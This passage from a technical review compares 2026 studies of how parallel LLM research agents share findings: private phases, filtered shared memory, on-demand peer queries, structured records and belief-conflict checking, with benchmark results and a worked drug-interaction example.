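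Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that groups were more likely to improve after talking when their first estimates included a few extreme values, which can pull an average far from the truth. This exception probably matters little for research agents that vote on the name of an enzyme, since a vote has no average for one extreme answer to distort.

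### A practical method for meetings

Meeting organizers have long used a procedure that resembles a private phase. In the nominal group technique, which André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970, people first write down their ideas in silence. They then take turns reading out one idea at a time, without debate, while someone lists them all. The group discusses the list only once it is complete, and at the end each member ranks the ideas in private.

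Research on brainstorming supports working alone before sharing. Bernstein and colleagues cite earlier work in which sharing ideas at the beginning reduced their number and quality. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, found that groups whose members first worked alone produced more and better ideas than groups that worked together throughout. However, generating ideas is only part of answering a research question, and people in a meeting have problems that agents do not, such as waiting for their turn to speak.

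The technique also requires every member to read out an idea in each turn until the ideas run out, whereas solvers in Mutual-Evolve can finish without posting anything.

### When each member has a different part of the answer

Working alone cannot succeed if no single member has enough information. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member read all the information, 83 percent of groups chose the strongest candidate. When the researchers divided that candidate's strengths among the members, only 18 percent of groups chose that candidate, although each group still had all the facts between them and could discuss them.

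The students talked mostly about what they already had in common. In 1987, Stasser and Titus offered a simple explanation. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability m, and k people know it, the chance that it comes up is

$$1-(1-m)^k$$

With m = 0.3, a fact comes up 76 percent of the time if all four members know it, but 30 percent of the time if only one does. Solvers face a similar problem because their searches give them different evidence on the same question. By round 10, C may be the only one with evidence about CYP2C9. Ending the private phase lets C post this evidence but does not ensure that it will.

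*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) set up an extreme case with language models. In one task, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298, another the digits of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither saw the other's number. Each could save notes in a store that the instructions presented as part of its own workspace, without mentioning other agents.

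When the two GPT-6 Astra agents shared a store, both gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. When each had a private store, the number fell to 0 of 50. In a second version, built independently by another researcher, it fell from 47 to 0. The zeros follow from the design, since neither agent could work out the product alone. They show how badly isolation can fail, but not how many research questions are like this. The isolated agents also used their stores more, averaging 6.2 operations each in the first version, compared with 5.0 when they shared.

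The agents' instructions in the experiment included the words "check your workspace again before submitting". Removing these words reduced the number of successful runs with a shared store from 49 to 1 in the first version and from 47 to 0 in the second. Every agent looked at the store at the start, when it was still empty, and the partner typically saved its first result one step later. Nearly all the agents with the instruction looked again after that, but none of the agents without it did.

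Claude Sonnet 5 agents, by contrast, rarely saved their intermediate results, so at most one of 50 runs succeeded in each version. When the researchers put the results in the store beforehand, 48 runs succeeded in one version and all 50 in the other. The agents didn't know that anyone else could read their notes, so they might have saved more if they had known they had teammates. Still, opening a workspace helps only if solvers post what they know and read again after others have posted.

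### Duplicated work with and without sharing

Sharing does not always prevent repeated work. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines a run of CORAL, a system in which parallel agents choose their own experiments and share notes and results. Four agents were rewriting libexpat, a library for reading XML files, in assembly language. Two of them started from equivalent code and chose the same next feature, a check for duplicate attribute names. One submitted it and raised the best score from 8.42 to 8.74. The other, which had last read the shared log before that submission, submitted a nearly identical version two minutes later and also scored 8.74.

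Both agents noticed the overlap, and both then identified the same next task. The second agent posted a note claiming it so that others would avoid it. But the first agent had last checked the notes before the claim appeared, so it built the feature too, and both versions scored 9.79. Within 13 minutes, both agents had built the same two features.

Isolation did not prevent duplication either. Zhang and colleagues built a system in which an advisor agent gives each worker a different task and workers cannot see one another's files. In one test, the advisor still proposed tasks, but the program withheld them from the workers. In each of three runs, all three workers at some point started from the same code and added the same feature. Zhang and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the frequency of such duplication is unknown, but the cases show that copies of one model can make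 the same choice without contact. When they do, a private phase has little diversity to protect.

Giving the workers different tasks dealt with this more directly. Withholding the advisor's assignments reduced average progress in every comparison, and the advisor used less than 0.6 percent of the system's tokens. For the fluvastatin question, one solver could similarly look up how the body breaks down fluvastatin, and another could look up which enzymes fluconazole blocks, before either has read anything from the others.

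## Limiting what is shared and who reads it

A private phase holds back every finding for a time, including true ones that would save other solvers work. Solvers could instead share early but pass on less. A filter can keep some findings out of the shared workspace, or each solver can read only what it asks for. Researchers published three such designs in 2026.

### A filter in front of the shared memory

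*Learning to Share* describes a system in which each solver is a small team. Its managing agent plans the work and calls on helpers that browse the web, read files or run code. After every step, a language model summarizes the result in 15 to 20 words, and a small program called the controller decides whether to add the step to a memory that all the teams share. The managing agents see every summary in the memory and can open the full result behind each one.

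The controller is a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It receives the question, the summaries already in memory and the new step, all converted to lists of numbers, and decides whether to admit the step. Since nobody can say in advance which steps will help other teams, the researchers trained it on outcomes. The system attempted each of 33 training tasks several times, and the controller's decisions earned credit when a run produced better answers than other runs of the same task. Admitting a step earned extra credit if a managing agent later opened it and the run scored above zero. A penalty for admitting steps made the controller less likely to admit everything.

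This training rewards steps for being used in successful runs, whether or not they are true. If A's claim about statins enters the memory and B opens it, but C still finds CYP2C9 and the system answers correctly, admitting A's claim earns the bonus. The controller also has no tools for checking claims, and it never revises or deletes an entry. Every team reads the summaries, so a summary that drops the word "many" can mislead teams that never open the review behind it.

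The table gives results for three teams using GPT-5.1 on AssistantBench (181 web tasks) and GAIA (165 tasks for general-purpose assistants).

| What enters the shared memory | AssistantBench score | Time per task | GAIA score | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (isolated teams) | 24.0% | 1,389 s | 47.9% | 1,005 s |
| Every step | 23.0% | 784 s | 44.2% | 967 s |
| Steps chosen by an untrained language model | 25.7% | 856 s | 45.8% | 853 s |
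| Steps chosen by the trained controller | 26.7% | 882 s | 49.1% | 792 s |

The controller saved a lot of time, but its effect on accuracy is less certain. On GAIA, it led to two more right answers than isolation and eight more than sharing every step, but chance alone would typically produce a gap of about nine. The gains were larger with a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, whose GAIA score rose from 24.8 to 30.4 percent. Its score also rose by 5.5 to 6.7 points with two, five and ten teams, and four gains of similar size are less likely to be luck.

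The controller was not very selective. It admitted 85 percent of steps on AssistantBench, while the untrained model admitted 44 percent and scored slightly lower. The paper's example of a rejected step is a script that crashed while reading a data file. Leaving the script out reduces clutter, but another team may then write the same faulty script, the kind of repetition Mutual-Evolve's error bank is meant to prevent.

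### Notes that agents consult for a purpose

In *AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), each agent works until its record reaches a set length, 64,000 tokens in the main tests. A language model called the hub then condenses that stretch of work into a note on what the agent established, tried and ruled out. The note replaces the full text in the agent's record, and the hub stores the original.

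Another agent can send the hub a question, such as how the body breaks down fluvastatin, and list the stretches of work whose notes look relevant. The hub reads those stretches in full and writes an answer. The asking agent therefore chooses the subject, but the hub selects what to include, first in the note and again in the answer. The hub is instructed to separate confirmed findings from tentative ones, but it can judge them only from the agents' own records. If A's record treats the CYP3A4 claim as settled, the hub has little basis for calling it tentative.

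Hu and colleagues tested teams of two agents on 200 questions each from BrowseComp, which has hard web-search questions, and Humanity's Last Exam. They compared AgentFugue with a single agent and with two systems in which a manager directs other agents.

| Model and arrangement | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, single agent | 56.2% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, better of the two managed systems | 59.0% | 44.0% |
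| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, AgentFugue | 71.2% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, single agent | 36.0% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, better of the two managed systems | 45.2% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, AgentFugue | 50.0% | 41.0% |

These gains are large, but the main comparison doesn't include two isolated agents that take the same notes, and condensing old work could help an agent even if no other agent reads the notes. Each AgentFugue agent also had up to 150 rounds to work, compared with 100 for each agent under a manager.

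AgentFugue also delays sharing, because an agent shares nothing until its record reaches a set length. When Hu and colleagues varied this length on BrowseComp, accuracy was 47.5 percent at 16,000 tokens, 58.0 percent at 32,000, 50.0 percent at 64,000 and 36.0 percent at 128,000. Mutual-Evolve's accuracy also rose and then fell as its private phase got longer. But AgentFugue's record length also affects how much work each note must condense and how much old text the agent carries, and Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to those effects rather than to the timing of sharing.

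They also traced two runs in detail, each with three agents. In one, the question was when a nineteenth-century shop in Shanghai opened. One agent read a teammate's notes, which listed six shops the teammate had considered, objections to each, and a line of search the teammate had not yet tried. The agent followed that line and found the right year, 1853. The notes helped even though their author, like the third agent, gave a wrong answer.

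The other run ended with a wrong answer. The question gave eight clues about a historic building, and the right answer was Fort Henry. The agents found a Texas prison farm that matched one unusual clue, about a person whose father had taught at a university. In their notes, they repeatedly called the farm the only confirmed match for that clue, but they also recorded that the town's population did not fit. One agent asked the hub for similar sites, and the hub replied that the farm probably did not fit. Two steps later the agent chose the farm anyway, with 65 percent confidence, and explained away the clues that did not match.

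The agent appears to have written the note behind that reply itself, so the run is not a clean example of an error passing between agents. Still, the contrary evidence survived both rounds of condensing, and the agent that read it ignored it. Hu and colleagues suggest recording whether each candidate is still active or ruled out, and blocking any final answer that fails a firm requirement.

### Questions to one peer

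*Ask on Demand* (2026) addresses the problem that a finding may seem unimportant until another solver needs it many steps later. Its solvers request information when they need it instead of writing notes for one another. Each request states what the solver needs, what it already knows and what it will decide with the answer. For example, C might write that it needs to know which enzyme breaks down fluvastatin, that it already knows fluconazole blocks both CYP2C9 and CYP3A4, and that the answer will determine which of those two enzymes matters here.

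A small language model, called the gate, approves or denies the request. If it approves, a search program compares the wording of the request with the other solvers' records and picks the peer with the best-matching passage. A language model then writes a reply from that peer's records, with citations and exact excerpts, while the peer keeps working.

To train the gate, the researchers saved the whole team's state at the moment of a request, then continued the run both with the request approved and with it denied. They repeated this 5 to 20 times for each request. The gate learned to approve a request when approval improved the team's result on average, or when it left the result unchanged and saved tokens.

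The exact excerpts would help in the fluvastatin case. If the best match for C's request is the review that A read, C sees the review's wording, including the "many" that A left out. The searchable records also exclude replies that a peer received from others, so a peer cannot directly forward a borrowed claim as its own finding. But the claim can still influence what the peer searches for next, and those searches enter its record.

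A wrong finding can pass at several other points. The gate approves or rejects the request before anyone has seen the answer. The search program ranks passages with matching words higher, so a misleading passage about statins may outrank a correct one that uses different terms. The solver gets a reply from only one peer, so it may not learn that another has contrary evidence.

The researchers tested teams of three agents on 120 AppWorld tasks, which involve operating simulated apps, and 200 WebShop tasks, which involve finding and buying products in a simulated store. They also built versions of the two earlier designs. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three repetitions.

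| Sharing method | AppWorld, Qwen3.5-35B | AppWorld, Qwen3.5-4B | WebShop, Qwen3.5-35B | WebShop, Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (isolated solvers) | 53.89 | 27.50 | 42.50 | 27.17 |
| Periodic sharing | 54.72 | 24.72 | 42.67 | 29.67 |
| *Learning to Share*, adapted | 54.44 | 31.39 | 43.50 | 28.33 |
| AgentFugue, adapted | 59.72 | 29.17 | 43.17 | 31.83 |
| *Ask on Demand* | 62.78 | 31.11 | 45.50 | 32.33 |

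Ask on Demand led in three of the four settings. In the fourth, AppWorld with the smaller model, the adapted version of *Learning to Share* completed one more task out of 360 attempts. Ask on Demand's largest lead over isolated solvers was 8.9 points, on AppWorld with the larger model. Judging by how much the scores varied between repetitions, that lead is about 2.6 standard errors. Its lead over periodic sharing in the same setting is only about 1.6 standard errors, because the scores for periodic sharing varied more.

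The comparison with the two earlier designs is uneven because the researchers trained the gate for Ask on Demand but ran the other two with an untrained model in place of their trained controllers. Using the larger model and an untrained gate, Ask on Demand completed 57.50 percent of AppWorld tasks, less than the adapted AgentFugue. Without any gate, it completed 56.67 percent. Most of its advantage in that setting therefore came from learning which requests to approve, while asking a peer on demand added only about three points by itself.

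The study also measured how much the solvers' searches differed. For solvers i and j, let uᵢⱼ be the number of app functions or products that only one of them accessed, and tᵢⱼ the number that at least one of them accessed. The diversity of N solvers is

$$D = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{u_{ij}}{t_{ij}}$$

Diversity is the share of a pair's combined items that only one of the two solvers accessed, averaged over all pairs of solvers. Coverage is the number of different items the whole team accessed. If one solver opens pages 1 and 2 and another opens pages 3 and 4, diversity is 1 and coverage is 4. If the first opens pages 1 to 4 and the second opens pages 3 to 6, diversity falls to 0.67 but coverage rises to 6.

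In the experiments, too, diversity and coverage did not always change together. On AppWorld, Ask on Demand had the highest average diversity of any method, but about the same coverage as isolated solvers. On WebShop, its diversity was slightly lower than that of isolated solvers, but the team looked at more products. Lower diversity therefore does not always mean that a team has searched less, which matters for any test of whether a private phase works by keeping solvers different.

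### Whether a filter can tell true claims from false ones

None of these three studies measured how often false findings entered the exchange or how many solvers adopted them. Their accuracy gains could come from less repeated work or less distracting text, even if errors spread as before. Misleading entries or clutter could explain why scores were lower when every step entered the shared memory.

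Li and colleagues did measure false claims directly, in tests of filters simpler than the trained controller. In each run, a single rule decided which of the agents' claims entered the shared store. The ranges below cover the four models they tested, including Claude Opus 5.

| Rule for admitting a claim | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| At least one cited source supports it and none contradicts it | 11–100% | 10–96% |
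| A language model approves it | 33–100% | 32–100% |
| Two apparently separate sources support it | 12–31% | 5–13% |
| An authoritative source supports it and none contradicts it | 12–16% | 13–48% |

Only the last rule admitted a larger share of true claims than of false ones, and it did so with three of the four models. The language-model judges either admitted nearly every claim or rejected true and false claims at about the same rate. A rule that admits fewer claims can look safe in such a test while discarding most of the useful ones.

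The rule about authoritative sources also depended on correct labels. Li and colleagues gave one agent a false claim and a reworded copy of it. The rule blocked the claim when the copy was labeled as ordinary web text, and no reader repeated it. When the copy was labeled as coming from an official register, readers repeated the claim 70 percent of the time.

Stopping Claude Opus 5 agents from reading the store cut the number of claims they proposed from 8.3 to 2.2 per run, but the total number of false entries fell only from 28 to 27. Agents had proposed most of the extra claims after reading the store, while the false entries came mainly from the sources they started with. Research solvers find their own sources, so reading a false entry could lead them to further errors that could not arise in this experiment.

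### Keeping an observation apart from its interpretation

An agent reading a shared finding could judge it for itself if the record carried enough information. *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents each work on a whole research task, such as making a program run faster, and a leader agent passes findings among them. Each record has separate parts for the observed result, the proposed interpretation, the conditions tested, the remaining uncertainty and references to the supporting material.

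In this format, A's post about CYP3A4 might read as follows:

- Observed result: a review reports that many statins interact with this group of antifungals through CYP3A4.
- Interpretation: fluconazole harmed the patient by blocking CYP3A4.
- Conditions tested: the review discusses simvastatin and atorvastatin in detail.
- Remaining uncertainty: A has not looked up fluvastatin.
- Reference: the page that A read.

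C can accept the first line and still doubt the second, because the third shows that the evidence is about other drugs. The fourth line gives C something to look up. A one-line post that names CYP3A4 doesn't let C do any of this.

The format also affects who receives a finding. The sender labels each one as an unresolved problem or a positive finding it considers supported. The leader may pass an unresolved problem to only one agent besides the one that reported it, so that a doubtful diagnosis does not occupy the whole team. The leader can send positive findings to any agent that might use them. To change a label from problem to positive, the sender must add at least one new reference. The program checks that the reference exists, but not that it proves the claim. Agents can also look up public records themselves, and nothing forces them to compare the tested conditions with their own before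 they use a finding.

Zhou and colleagues compared four isolated agents with four that shared findings on four tasks, each of which was to speed up a program for graphics processors. With GPT-6 Astra, sharing produced a faster program on all four tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, sharing produced a faster program on one task but programs that ran 31 and 13 percent slower on two others, and every version failed the fourth. Agents that shared findings and also had different research roles produced the fastest program in all seven remaining cases. The study did not repeat any runs or measure the benefit of the record format separately.

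### When the writer is wrong about its own certainty

Some parts of such a record depend more on the writer's judgment than others. A can list the drugs in its review correctly even if it has misunderstood why they matter. But it will note that it has not looked up fluvastatin only if it realizes that fluvastatin might be different. If A believes that all statins behave alike, it will leave the uncertainty field blank and label the claim positive. The record then looks more careful than a one-line post but contains the same mistake, and the label allows the leader to send it to everyone.

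Agents are often overconfident about their own work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22 percent of the time predicted a 77 percent success rate. Estimates made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than a review afterward, even though the agent knew less. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their actual success rate, and suggests that an agent tends to justify an action once it has committed to it. If so, a solver that has spent ten private rounds on one theory may misjudge how certain its first post should sound.

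A certainty label is useful only if wrong findings receive it less often than right ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 percent of posts are right, and that solvers mark 90 percent of their right posts and 80 percent of their wrong posts as certain. The chance that a post marked as certain is right is

$$\frac{0.7\times 0.9}{0.7\times 0.9+0.3\times 0.8}\approx 0.72$$

The label only raises the reader's confidence from 70 to 72 percent. If solvers marked 20 percent of their wrong posts as certain, the label would raise that confidence to 91 percent.

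Ordinary hedging words have the same weakness. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research showing that words such as "probably" do not reliably match a model's internal confidence. Readers may still respond strongly to them, as the models in Kwon's experiments did. A misplaced "probably" could therefore lead solvers to dismiss a true finding.

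Training can improve stated confidence, but perhaps not in the way parallel solvers need. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched its eventual results. The agent got better at recognizing which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. Parallel solvers all attempt the same question, so a signal that the question is hard does not help C judge whether A's attempt is more reliable than its own.

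The agent that receives a finding can misuse even an accurate label. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) warns that agents may ignore one another's confidence scores or respond to them wrongly, so it trains them to use the scores as well as produce them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, found that the models they tested were less overconfident about a result when it came with a signal of the sender's uncertainty. They argue that a single number or sentence leaves out much of the sender's doubt, such as which part of a finding is weak. In a test with a small model, signals taken from its internal activity conveyed uncertainty better than a score or a written explanation. Developers who rent a model from another company usually can't use this approach because they don't have access to the model's internals.

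A record of where a finding came from is useful even if the finding's writer was overconfident. In one project that *Beyond Memory* describes, agents counted models' hedged replies as positive evidence, which inflated a measure of how many questions the models had answered. A later audit caught the mistake because the entries recorded the experiments behind them. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) goes further and describes a memory that ignores how certain models say they are and scores only evidence that the surrounding software has verified. For A's post, such software could confirm that the review exists and contains the quoted sentence, but somebody would still have to notice that the sentence is not about fluvastatin.

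## Finding and correcting wrong findings during the search

Another solver may already have evidence that a post is wrong. In the fluvastatin case, A believes that the interaction occurs through CYP3A4, while C has a page showing that CYP2C9 breaks down most of the drug. A program that compares the two beliefs can flag a probable mistake, even if it cannot identify which solver made it.

Agents working alone tend to check their work late. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 193 runs in which single agents worked on command-line tasks. Checking made up at most 14 percent of the agents' output and was most common near the end. The third of runs with the most checking succeeded 74 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the third with the least. This doesn't prove that checking caused the success, since an agent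 that is doing well may have more finished work to check.

### How ExComm compares beliefs

In *ExComm* (2026), researchers at KAIST, Amazon and Together AI built a system that looks for conflicts while solvers are still working.

Each solver keeps a list of its beliefs about the problem and a plan of tasks. In each step, it picks a task from the plan, carries it out with tools, and updates both documents, so one step can take several rounds. After every step, the system does the following:

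1. It collects the beliefs of all the solvers.
2. A language model looks for claims that cannot all be true and records which solver made each one. It may also flag a single solver's claim that looks wrong by itself.
3. A separate process with its own tools works out which claim is right. The solvers never see one another's beliefs.
4. The system sends the result, with a short justification, only to the solvers involved in the conflict.
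5. Those solvers add the result to their beliefs without deleting what they believed before.
6. A language model compares the solvers' plans. If some are too alike, it tells one or more solvers to try a different approach.

Suppose two solvers need the largest two-digit number divisible by both 6 and 8. One finds 96, but the other stops at 72. The checking process runs a Python program, confirms that both numbers qualify, and reports that 96 is larger. If both solvers had planned to count down from 100, the system could tell one of them to list the multiples of 6 instead and keep those divisible by 8.

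The fifth step protects solvers when the checking process makes a mistake. In one task, it confused two units and "corrected" a valid calculation. The solvers still had their own calculation beside the correction, so they noticed the mistake and answered correctly. If the system had overwritten their beliefs, they would all have held the same wrong value, and there would have been no conflict to detect later.

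Correcting the agents' beliefs, and not just asking for a new plan, also addresses a common failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. In 29 of them, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the error.

Unlike the message-checking program by Xie and colleagues, ExComm can detect a problem without a record of confirmed facts, but it still needs tools that can resolve it. For the fluvastatin question, the checking process could look up which enzyme breaks down the drug, a much narrower task than answering the whole question. But if A wrote only that "statins" interact with antifungals through CYP3A4, the comparing model would have to identify the conflict between this general claim and C's page about one statin.

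### How many errors appear as conflicts

ExComm tested how many errors such comparisons could reveal. It ran four isolated solvers built on Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small Google model, on questions from GAIA and AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. Three language models looked for factual errors in each solver's record, using worked solutions for comparison. For each error, they then checked what the other three solvers had written by that step.

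| What the other solvers had written | AIME | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| At least one made a different claim on the same point | 71.5% | 67.0% |
| None discussed the point | 22.9% | 19.4% |
| All made the same error | 5.6% | 13.6% |

Comparing beliefs could therefore reveal about two-thirds of the errors or more. Only one solver has to disagree, whereas voting works only if the right answer has the most support. In the isolated fluvastatin run, CYP3A4 wins the vote three to one, but C's disagreement is enough to trigger a check.

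These percentages measure what a comparison could catch, not what ExComm caught. The judges knew where the errors were, while ExComm has to find conflicts without a worked solution. A conflict also counts if both claims are wrong, and the checking process then has to find the right answer itself.

The percentages also depend on how well language models locate errors. If a judge places an error too late in a run, the other solvers have had more time to form a contrary belief by that point, so the share of conflicts looks too high. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's o3 chose the same step as the first mistake in only 21 of 57 coding runs. Two newer judges each marked a mistake in at least 8 of 10 successful runs, while a human reader marked at most one.

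Models may be better at recognizing what kind of error occurred than at finding where it began. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with two human annotators 88.0 percent of the time about which kinds of error a run contained, and the annotators agreed with each other 86.8 percent of the time. ExComm's judges also had worked solutions, which should have helped them.

### Accuracy and error recovery

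The main tests used Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. In the table, every method except the single agent uses four solvers and takes their most common answer. Tree search develops several possible lines of work and keeps the most promising ones. GAIA's three levels run from easiest to hardest.

| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GAIA Level 1 | GAIA Level 2 | GAIA Level 3 | Average |
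|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, single agent | 61.4% | 46.1% | 35.8% | 21.5% | 5.9% | 34.1% |
| Gemini, isolated solvers | 65.3% | 52.2% | 44.0% | 28.5% | 9.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemini, isolated solvers that review their own work | 65.3% | 54.2% | 42.7% | 29.2% | 5.6% | 39.4% |
| Gemini, tree search | 67.2% | 53.9% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 10.2% | 40.5% |
| Gemini, ExComm | 72.5% | 60.6% | 52.2% | 30.8% | 14.8% | 46.2% |
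| Qwen, single agent | 76.9% | 60.0% | 53.7% | 38.8% | 16.4% | 49.2% |
| Qwen, isolated solvers | 84.2% | 70.6% | 61.7% | 46.8% | 20.1% | 56.7% |
| Qwen, isolated solvers that review their own work | 83.3% | 72.2% | 60.8% | 43.7% | 26.5% | 57.3% |
| Qwen, tree search | 78.3% | 62.8% | 58.7% | 45.3% | 16.7% | 52.4% |
| Qwen, ExComm | 87.8% | 75.8% | 69.5% | 49.8% | 28.7% | 62.3% |

The scores are averages over three runs, but the question sets are small. AIME has 30 problems a year, so ExComm's lead over tree search with Gemini on AIME 2024 is less than two problems. For GAIA Levels 1 and 2, the researchers used a 50-question sample to save money. ExComm had the highest score on every set with both models, and that consistency is better evidence than any single gap. With Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, it led on four of the five sets and averaged 63.0 percent, compared with 59.5 percent for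 the best alternative.

Some of the gain may come from extra computation. Doubling the number of isolated Gemini solvers to eight raised their average from 39.8 to 44.7 percent, only 1.5 points below ExComm with four. On AIME 2024, ExComm cost less than the eight isolated solvers but took a median of 10.5 minutes per question, compared with their 7.9.

The researchers also had the three judges estimate what share of factual errors the solvers corrected before answering. The table gives averages over the five question sets.

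| Method | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated solvers | 18.5% | 47.8% |
| Isolated solvers that review their own work | 19.9% | 57.7% |
| Tree search | 12.9% | 51.4% |
| ExComm | 38.7% | 61.8% |

ExComm roughly doubled the recovery rate with Gemini, but with Qwen it was only about four points better than having isolated solvers review their own work. The recovery rate also depends partly on accuracy. The judges had to find at least one uncorrected error in every run with a wrong answer, so a method that answers more questions correctly will tend to have a higher recovery rate for that reason alone.

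### Corrections and different plans

An ablation with Gemini added ExComm's parts one at a time. In the second row, corrections replace the solvers' earlier beliefs, while in the third, solvers keep both the corrections and their earlier beliefs.

| Version | AIME 2024 accuracy | GAIA Level 3 accuracy | AIME 2024 errors corrected | GAIA Level 3 errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated solvers | 65.3% | 9.0% | 32.6% | 9.7% |
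| With corrections that overwrite beliefs | 68.3% | 8.0% | 33.5% | 12.0% |
| With corrections added beside beliefs | 71.4% | 9.3% | 33.6% | 13.3% |
| With different plans as well (full ExComm) | 72.5% | 14.8% | 50.6% | 25.6% |

On GAIA Level 3, overwriting beliefs lowered accuracy from 9.0 to 8.0 percent, while the full method raised it to 14.8 percent. The researchers suggest that overwriting made the solvers too similar. But GAIA's public Level 3 set has only 26 questions. If they used that set, the drop is about a quarter of a question per run, which is far too small to support an explanation, and the rise is only about one and a half questions.

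On AIME, corrections alone raised the recovery rate by just one point, while different plans added 17, which is surprising for a method that is supposed to work by correcting errors. Solvers with different plans may produce more conflicts for the system to find, or they may be more likely to find a method that works. In one AIME problem, all the solvers planned to use coordinates until the system assigned one to use classical geometry, and only that solver found the answer. Testing different plans without corrections would help separate these explanations, but the ablation does not include that version.

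The researchers also adapted two older methods so that Gemini solvers could exchange work during the search. In debate, solvers read one another's progress. In mixture-of-agents, the system merges all their work after each step, and every solver continues from the merged version. The diversity score is 100 minus Self-BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences the solvers' records share. A higher score means the records are less alike.

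| Method | Average accuracy | Diversity of whole runs | Diversity at the same step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.0% | 53.0 | 44.2 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 42.6% | 4.2 | 12.1 |
| ExComm | 46.2% | 60.5 | 51.3 |

ExComm was the most accurate on average and had the most varied records. However, mixture-of-agents, whose solvers had nearly identical records, was slightly more accurate than debate and beat ExComm on GAIA Level 2 by 34.0 to 30.8 percent. Varied wording alone therefore does not explain the differences in accuracy.

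### Why early copying hides errors

A comparison can reveal an error only while solvers hold different beliefs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is r, the probability that both accept one is

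$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose A and C would each accept a false claim 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, they both accept it 4 percent of the time, so C contradicts 80 percent of A's errors. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.3, they both accept it 8.8 percent of the time, and C contradicts only 56 percent of A's errors. If C copies all of A's judgments, r is 1 and C contradicts none of them.

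A private phase keeps C from copying A before C has formed its own belief. ExComm's figures of 67.0 and 71.5 percent come from isolated solvers, and the share of visible conflicts would probably be lower if the solvers had shared a workspace from the first round. ExComm avoids this copying because its solvers read only the corrections, not one another's beliefs.

*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly the signal disappears. Three agents answered multiple-choice medical questions separately, read a report that summarized all three analyses, and answered again. The researchers tested three models and scored how well agreement separated right final answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a right answer has more agreement than a wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 50 percent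 is no better than a coin toss.

Agreement scored 62 to 69 percent before the agents read the report and 54 to 57 percent afterward. When one agent had the right answer and the other two agreed on a wrong one, the lone agent switched to the wrong answer 59 to 72 percent of the time.

The problem was how the agents came to agree. In a simulation where agents that were alone in their answer gave up right and wrong answers equally often, agreement again became nearly useless as a signal. When only those with wrong answers switched, the score stayed between 61 and 68 percent, although the agents agreed about as often. These agents had no tools for settling a disagreement, so a solver that has a page on fluvastatin might give up its answer less easily than they did.

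A system with a private phase could therefore compare its agents' beliefs just before sharing starts. In Mutual-Evolve, that would be the end of round 10, when C still holds its belief about CYP2C9 and the solvers can still use tools.

Comparing beliefs directly also catches disagreements that agents do not mention. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) presents a model in which discussion can overturn a wrong majority only if agents withhold dissent less often than a critical rate. Telling agents not to withhold dissent increased the benefit of discussion. ExComm does not need C to object, as long as C has recorded what it found.

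### Errors that every solver shares

If all four solvers believe CYP3A4 is the answer, comparing their beliefs won't show whether it is wrong. Using different models may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues gave 15 models true and false statements and used simple classifiers to read each model's judgments from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models judged true fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind of classifier, that share rose slightly. It depended as much on how often each model was wrong as on how correlated their errors were.

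The problem may also grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong. All of ExComm's solvers shared 5.6 to 13.6 percent of errors, but they used a small model, so the share could be higher with stronger ones.

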